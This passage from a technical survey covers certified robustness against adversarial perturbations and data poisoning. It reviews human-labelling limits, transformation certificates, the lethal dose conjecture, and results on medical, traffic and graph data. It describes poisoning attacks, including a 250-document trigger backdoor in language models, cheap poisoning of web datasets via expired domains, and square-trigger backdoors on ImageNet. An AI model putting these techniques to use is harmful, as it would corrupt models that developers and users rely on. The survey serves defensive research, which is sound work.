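In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this on MNIST. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, an attacker can darken white strokes to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4, which reduces the contrast from 1 to 0.2. The team wrote a program to search for the smallest change that would turn one digit into another, and ran it on 100 random test digits for each threat model. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced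 the limit.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the altered digit agreed on a new label.

| Allowed change | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Few pixels (ℓ0) | program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4 | program | 37% |
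| ℓ∞ 0.4 | hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4 and tested it on the digits altered by up to that amount. On the 100 digits altered by the program, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificates, but it agreed with the people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On those altered by hand, it agreed with the people on 12%, about the same as guessing.

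These results limit how high certified accuracy should go. If someone can turn a 3 into a 5 within the radius, a classifier that agrees with people must change its answer too, so it cannot be certified on the original 3. At a radius of 0.4, one person could do this for 88% of digits, so a classifier that always agreed with people would have a certified accuracy of at most about 12%. The network with 87% certified accuracy therefore agrees with people far less than a network with 12% could.

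The same calculation casts doubt on a standard benchmark, MNIST at radius 0.3. The limit there is about 74%, with a margin of error of 12 points because it was estimated from only 50 digits. Plain interval training and AD-CERT both certify about 94%, so roughly a fifth of the test set must be certified even though someone could turn those digits into others. Most digits stay readable at this radius, but any improvement above the limit comes from certifying more digits that can be changed. Scores at this radius are therefore a poor guide to which classifier is better, though they may still be useful for testing a proof technique.

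Counting pixels has the same problem when more pixels are changed. The successful ℓ0 changes altered a median of 25 pixels, well above the best median certificates on MNIST, which are 12 and 13 pixels. But Levine and Feizi's attack on randomised ablation had to change a median of 31 pixels, so some of the altered images may no longer have shown the original digit. Part of the gap between certificates and attacks may therefore not be worth closing.

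Training for robustness can make this failure more common. On digits that people relabelled after ℓ0 changes, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 80% of the time, while three networks designed to resist such changes or similar ones agreed between 38% and 58% of the time. Most of these comparisons involve only a few dozen digits and networks without certificates. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images improved agreement for networks trained at large ℓ∞ radii, but they still did worse than an undefended network.

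On CIFAR-10, current certificates are further from this limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best adversarially trained network at radius 8/255 and examined the 2,629 test images that it then misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images. The team judged that 727 of them, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer clearly showed the original class. For about two fifths of these, the network and most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer, and the others showed no clear object. The study is small, but it suggests that certified accuracy at this radius, which is about 40% at best so far, should not approach 100%.

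The problem is hard to solve by choosing a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as perfect classification. Such a distance would let anyone label every image correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

### Rotation, lighting and camera movement

Certificates based on pixel distance also exclude many changes that people barely notice. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 length 19. Brightening every value in a 224×224 colour photograph by 0.1 leaves the goldfinch in place but has a length of about 39. A certificate with a radius large enough to cover the brighter picture would also cover the pineapple.

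The alternative is to certify the transformation itself. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, point out that an attacker who rotates an image chooses only one number, the angle. Their method takes a vote over randomly transformed copies of the image and certifies a range of angles or brightness levels. Brightness shifts of 0.1 and 0.2 have the same combined effect as one of 0.3, so the reasoning behind ordinary smoothing still applies. Rotation is harder because it blends neighbouring pixels, so two rotations in a row differ slightly from a single one, and the proof also needs a bound on this error.

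TSS certifies robustness to rotation, scaling, shifts, blur, brightness and contrast changes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet is 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Such certificates are needed because random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

Camera movement also changes perspective. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) certify predictions for flat objects, such as road signs and runways, seen from a moving camera. They calculate how each pixel's value depends on the camera's position and angle, then give a verifier upper and lower bounds on that value.

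To obtain limits that hold for every angle, they use the fastest rate at which a pixel's value can change. Suppose a value is 0.30 at 0 degrees and 0.34 at 0.2 degrees, and cannot change by more than 0.5 per degree. Between those angles it can never exceed

(0.30 + 0.34)/2 + 0.5 × 0.2/2 = 0.37.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from VNN-COMP and a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, and found weaknesses to camera movement in both. Their guarantee is deterministic, but it assumes a flat scene, a known lens and nothing blocking the view.

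The patch certificates already described, which cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, apply to printed patches. The printed patch must fit within the certified shape in the camera image, and the certificate does not cover a shadow or reflection outside that shape.

Changes such as a different facial expression have no simple formula. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tests certificates for larger, meaningful changes on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the allowed changes with text prompts and cites earlier methods that use image generators instead. Such a certificate depends on a learned model of the change, so if that model represents snow badly, the certificate covers something other than real snow.

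As with evasion and poisoning, separate certificates for different changes do not cover those changes in combination. A certificate for rotations and another for an ℓ2 radius give no guarantee for an image that an attacker rotates and then alters slightly. TSS certifies some combinations of transformations directly, but an evaluator has to choose them in advance, and an attacker can use a combination the evaluator did not choose.

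## Whether results carry over to real training data and other domains

Levine and Feizi's best median certificate for CIFAR-10 covers nine inserted or deleted images, or 0.018% of the 50,000 training images. The protection this gives depends on how many examples a real attacker can poison, and on whether the figure would be larger or smaller for other training data.

### How much data attackers can poison

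Many web datasets are lists of URLs from which each developer downloads the images. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change the images at its URLs. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images, compared with five for the same share of CIFAR-10. They showed that an attacker could get poisoned images into the data, but did not show how those images would affect a model trained on them.

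In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

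Wang and Feizi poisoned ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels by putting a trigger, a black square, in the centre of randomly chosen training images and changing those images' labels to one target class. The table shows how often a single network and Deep Partition Aggregation with 16 models gave the target label to test images with the same square.

| Black square | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Success, one network | Success, vote of 16 |
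|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 0.0025% | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 0.01% | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 1 pixel | 384 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 0.1% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 0.3% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

A 16-member vote can certify at most eight insertions or deletions. It withstood far more poisoned images than that with the one-pixel trigger, but failed against 128 images with the larger square trigger.

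These counts can't be compared directly with the nine images on CIFAR-10, because a planted trigger works only if the attacker also alters the test input, and the CIFAR-10 certificates apply to unaltered test images. A closer comparison for the nine images is the roughly 50 that Shafahi and colleagues needed against an undefended network.

### Does the number or the share matter?

An attacker's budget can be a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the dataset. A fixed number becomes a smaller share as the dataset grows. Wang and Feizi found that attacks become less successful when the training set shrinks and the poisoned share stays the same. They call this "poisoning overfitting" and use it to explain why voting among 16 models helps beyond the certified range. Each model trains on the same share of poisoned images as a single network would, but only a sixteenth of the number.

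The one-pixel results support the view that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images per model. Dividing 1,281 poisoned images among three models, or 3,843 among nine, gives each model about 427. The attack succeeded 15.5% of the time with three models and 16.9% with nine, even though the poisoned share of each model's training data was three times as high with nine. With the larger square and 32 poisoned images per model, the attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against one network and 92.2% against a vote of four, so the share mattered too.

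The language-model result also suggests that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. If about 250 documents are enough at any size, collecting more clean text does not protect a model trained in the usual way. The result does not settle whether more data could protect a model trained with a good defence.

### The lethal dose conjecture

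Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed an answer. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean training examples from which any learning method can predict the right label with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that no method can tolerate more than on the order of

N / n

poisoned examples in a training set of N. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data, and can both insert and delete examples, can make any method do no better than guessing. The conjecture leaves the constant factor open. It also applies to each input separately, so an easily recognised digit should tolerate more poison than an ambiguous one.

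Intuitively, if a method needs n examples to learn and one example in n is poisoned, the smallest sample it can learn from will contain about one poisoned example. A more precise argument compares two possible sources of data that call for different labels on the same test input. Suppose the total variation distance δ between them, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is 0.01. Wang and colleagues prove that after n examples, the chance of a method giving a particular answer can differ between the sources by at most nδ. For that difference to reach one half, the method needs at least 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 examples. They also prove that an attacker can make N examples from one source look exactly like data from the other by changing δN of them on average, or 500 out of 50,000. Halving δ to 0.005 raises the minimum number of examples to 100 and reduces the attacker's changes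 to 250.

"Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning" proves its conjecture for three artificial tasks: matching groups of inputs to labels, memorising unrelated inputs, and separating Gaussian clusters. There is no proof for photographs or neural networks.

If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already optimal up to a constant factor, provided its base classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. If each classifier trains on n examples, and the top two labels receive shares p₁ and p₂ of the votes, the certificate is about

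(p₁ − p₂) × N / (2n).

With N = 50,000, n = 1,000, p₁ = 60% and p₂ = 20%, this gives 10 changes. Doubling the training set to 100,000 images would give 20, the same share of the training set. The next table applies the ratio N/n to results from earlier sections, where n is the number of training images per model.

| Dataset | Images per model (n) | N/n | Median certificate | Share of training set |
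|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% |
| GTSRB | 784 | 50 | 20 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 0.018% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 427,056 | 3 | none (at most 1 for any image) | at most 0.00008% |

The table illustrates the conjecture but does not test it, because the number of models limits the certificate by construction. It does show that a larger dataset does not necessarily tolerate more poison. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but its 1,000 classes make n so much larger that the ratio falls.

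The conjecture also gives a rough test of whether a defence is possible. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the data, as in the LAION estimate, controls one example in 10,000. Under the conjecture, a defence can then work only for inputs whose labels a model can learn from about 10,000 examples or fewer, up to the unknown constant. The 250-document result does not contradict the conjecture, which limits the best possible defence and does not guarantee anything about ordinary training.

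### Getting more from each training image

The conjecture suggests improving poisoning defences by finding classifiers that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this with AutoAugment, a published set of rules for randomly distorting training images. The new classifiers matched the old ones' accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on GTSRB. The defence could therefore use more partitions at similar accuracy, which roughly doubled the attack size it could certify against on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB.

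These gains are far larger than those from finite aggregation or run-off elections, which changed the voting. But the distortions may not account for all of the improvement. The new classifiers also trained with batches of 16 images instead of 128, and on CIFAR-10 they made 600 passes through the data instead of 200. They therefore received about 24 times as many parameter updates on CIFAR-10, and about 40 times as many on GTSRB. Training the old classifiers for as many updates would show how much the distortions contributed.

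Results on ImageNet show how much classifiers still have to improve. Wang and Feizi recommend choosing the number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed for acceptable accuracy, which is N/n. A developer can estimate this with little compute by training one model on a fraction of the data. Voting cannot make up for training each classifier on too little data. On ImageNet, a vote of three models was only three percentage points more accurate than one of them alone.

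Splitting the data reduces accuracy less on easier tasks. When a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the top 100 guesses, accuracy falls from 97.0% for a single network to 83.2% for a vote of 16 networks. Aggregation may therefore be practical on very large datasets if they have few, broad classes.

### Pretrained features and outside data

A developer can reduce n further by using features learned from other data. In the best case analysed by Wang and colleagues, a perfect feature extractor groups the images by class, and the model only has to learn which label belongs to which group. The number of examples it needs then grows in proportion to the number of classes. A model trained on CIFAR-10 could tolerate on the order of 50,000 / 10 = 5,000 poisoned images, and one trained on ImageNet on the order of 1,281,167 / 1,000 ≈ 1,300, because the attacker needs to corrupt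 only one class.

The certificate does not cover the data used to train the feature extractor. If 50 models share one extractor, an attacker who corrupts it may change all 50 votes. A developer who uses an extractor trained on web images has a certificate for 50,000 labelled photographs, but also relies on hundreds of millions of images that it does not cover. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that images of this kind can be replaced cheaply. Using such an extractor may raise the certified radius while making the whole system easier to poison.

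Evasion certificates apply to the trained network, whatever data it was trained on. Poisoned data from outside sources could therefore shrink the certified radius, as in the attack by Mehra and colleagues, but the certificates would still be valid.

Jia and colleagues built a poisoning defence that classifies images by their nearest neighbours. Its features come from a fixed formula that summarises the direction of edges in an image, so they need no outside data. At low clean accuracy, the defence tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation. When Wang and colleagues gave Deep Partition Aggregation a nearest-neighbour classifier with the same features, it became about as robust. The advantage had come from the features and the classifier rather than from a better way of combining votes, so a comparison of two poisoning defences should give both the same features.

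Outside information can also enter through the training recipe. AutoAugment's rules for CIFAR-10 came from a search on CIFAR-10 itself, so a poisoned image could in principle have influenced the rules and every model trained with them. The rules developed for ImageNet brought a similar gain on CIFAR-10, so the improvement does not depend on searching CIFAR-10.

### Medical images

Dhar and colleagues tested their smoothing defence, HyCAS, on medical images as well as on CIFAR-10. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, and NIH-CXR contains chest X-rays. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5. ARS is an earlier defence that adapts the smoothing to each image.

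| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Plain smoothing | ARS | HyCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 41.3% | 50.2% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 23.2% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| HAM10000 | 0.5 | 52.1% | 55.1% | 60.4% |
| HAM10000 | 1.0 | 12.2% | 32.8% | 36.6% |
| NIH-CXR | 0.5 | 39.9% | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| NIH-CXR | 1.0 | 21.8% | 33.3% | 40.9% |

The CIFAR-10 ranking held on both medical datasets, but the comparison included only three methods. On two other datasets, one of eye scans and one of tissue slides, HyCAS again outperformed ARS and DRS, another variant of smoothing. ARS and DRS were nearly tied on the eye scans at radius 0.5.

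Several of the paper's figures make this weak evidence. It reports that plain smoothing at σ = 0.25 certifies 10.5% of HAM10000 and 15.7% of NIH-CXR at radius 1.0, but its stated settings allow no radius above 0.95. It also reports a clean accuracy for ARS on HAM10000 of 96.7% in the certified comparison and 69.8% in the comparison under attack. The networks were trained differently in the two experiments, but a 27-point gap needs an explanation.

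Class balance also affects what the HAM10000 scores mean. About two thirds of the dataset's images show ordinary moles. If the certified images had the same mix, a classifier that always predicted "mole" would have a certified accuracy of about 67% at both radii, which is higher than HyCAS's. Medical evaluations should therefore report certified accuracy for each diagnosis.

The certified percentages are similar to those on CIFAR-10, but the same ℓ2 radius is a weaker guarantee on medical images because they are usually much larger.

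### Network traffic

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) certified the robustness of language models that read network traffic records and decide whether they show an attack. An attacker controls some features of a record, such as packet sizes, but not others, such as the server's response. Li therefore added noise only to the features the attacker controls, of which there are 14 to 27 depending on the dataset.

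In the paper's most striking comparison, Li's method certifies 76% of records on one dataset and ordinary smoothing certifies 4%. But the model was trained with noise only on the controllable features, whereas ordinary smoothing adds noise to all features. For a fairer comparison, Li also trained separate models for ordinary smoothing. The table gives both methods' certified accuracy in this comparison at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, with two or four noisy copies of each training record. Each pair lists Li's method first.

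| Dataset | Language model | Two noisy copies | Four noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3-8B | 76% / 57% | 61% / 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3-8B | 68% / 64% | 74% / 68% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3-8B | 82% / 99% | 88% / 99% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3-8B | 100% / 99% | 100% / 99% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3-8B | 4% / 67% | 76% / 58% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3-8B | 10% / 60% | 69% / 52% |

The ranking of methods changes from one dataset to another, and on RT-IoT2022 it reverses when the models are trained with more noise. Only 120 to 168 records were certified per dataset, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the reversals are too large to be explained that way. A method's advantage on one set of traffic records may therefore not carry over to another, even within the same field.

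Li did not test these methods on CIFAR-10, so the study cannot show whether a ranking of methods on images carries over. Models trained only on clean records certified between 14% and 57% of records on the first two datasets, so training with noise was essential here, as it was for images.

The size of the certificates is harder to judge. Running a language model is slow, so each record received only 200 noisy runs, which limits the radius to at most 0.46 at σ = 0.25. Several of the reported medians equal that limit.

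Euclidean distance is also a questionable measure for this attacker. Li lists the TCP flags, which are zeros or ones in the packet header, among the features an attacker can set exactly. Switching one flag is a change of length 1, more than twice the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25, so the certificate gives no guarantee against it. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags because an attacker within the radius cannot switch one, but a real attacker is not limited to that radius. The number of altered features would be a better measure for this attacker.

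Hammoudeh and Lowd's method outperformed randomised ablation on CIFAR-10 and on two tabular datasets, Weather and Ames. They also note that defences based on counting poisoned records typically certify against changes to less than 1% of the training set, which is far too little to cover an attacker who controls a sensor.

### Graphs

The clearest case of a CIFAR-10 result that did not carry over comes from graph data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In Cora-ML, for example, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and the task is to assign each paper to one of seven subjects. The attacker may flip labels or add and remove edges.

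With 1,000 partitions, Levine and Feizi's label-only defence still classified 89% of CIFAR-10 correctly. On Cora-ML, 80 partitions cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40% because the dataset has too few labels to divide. With 281 partitions, each model would receive four labels on average, too few to cover every subject, and the certificate still could not exceed 140 flips. The lethal dose conjecture would predict this for a small training set.

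Dividing the edges fails for a different reason: beyond about 50 partitions, hardly any nodes in a partition are still connected, so the models have little structure to learn from. A network that ignores the edges is a useful baseline because it is immune to any attack on them. On Cora-ML, plain partitioning was less accurate than this network even before any attack, so the edge certificates from partitioning had no practical value.

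Gosch and colleagues repaired the defence by expanding each model's training data. For label attacks, they spread each partition's few labels along the edges to neighbouring nodes, trained a network on the result, and added its most confident predictions as further labels. For edge attacks, they used a similar procedure to add likely edges. Because no partition uses another's labels or edges, one poisoned label or edge still affects only one vote. The added data restored clean accuracy on Cora-ML to about 80% in the label version and 76% in the edge version, and also raised certified accuracy considerably.

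The repair assumes that connected nodes usually belong to the same class, as papers that cite each other often do, so it would not suit a graph whose links mostly join different classes. Predicting new edges also takes too much computation for large graphs. Every version relies on the node features, such as the words in each paper, being trustworthy, and all the models share those features.

### Mapping what the test sets cover

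Cullen and colleagues argue that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are too alike for results on them to transfer reliably to other data. Adding datasets one at a time helps only if the new ones differ in ways that matter. They suggest borrowing instance space analysis, which maps where existing test cases lie in the space of possible inputs. Researchers could then see how much of that space a dataset covers and create data for the gaps.

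Cullen and colleagues propose mapping datasets by their properties but don't do so, and which properties to use is still open. The results so far suggest starting with the number of classes, the number of labelled examples per class, how far one feature can stand in for another, and which features an attacker controls. MNIST and Cora-ML would be far apart on such a map despite having similar numbers of classes, because MNIST has thousands of labelled examples per class and Cora-ML has a few hundred at most.

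They also want evaluators to report certified radii with context from the dataset. An ℓ2 radius of 2 might contain every other example in one dataset and none in another. Evaluators can provide this context without new theory by reporting, beside each certified radius, the distance from the test example to the nearest example of a different class.
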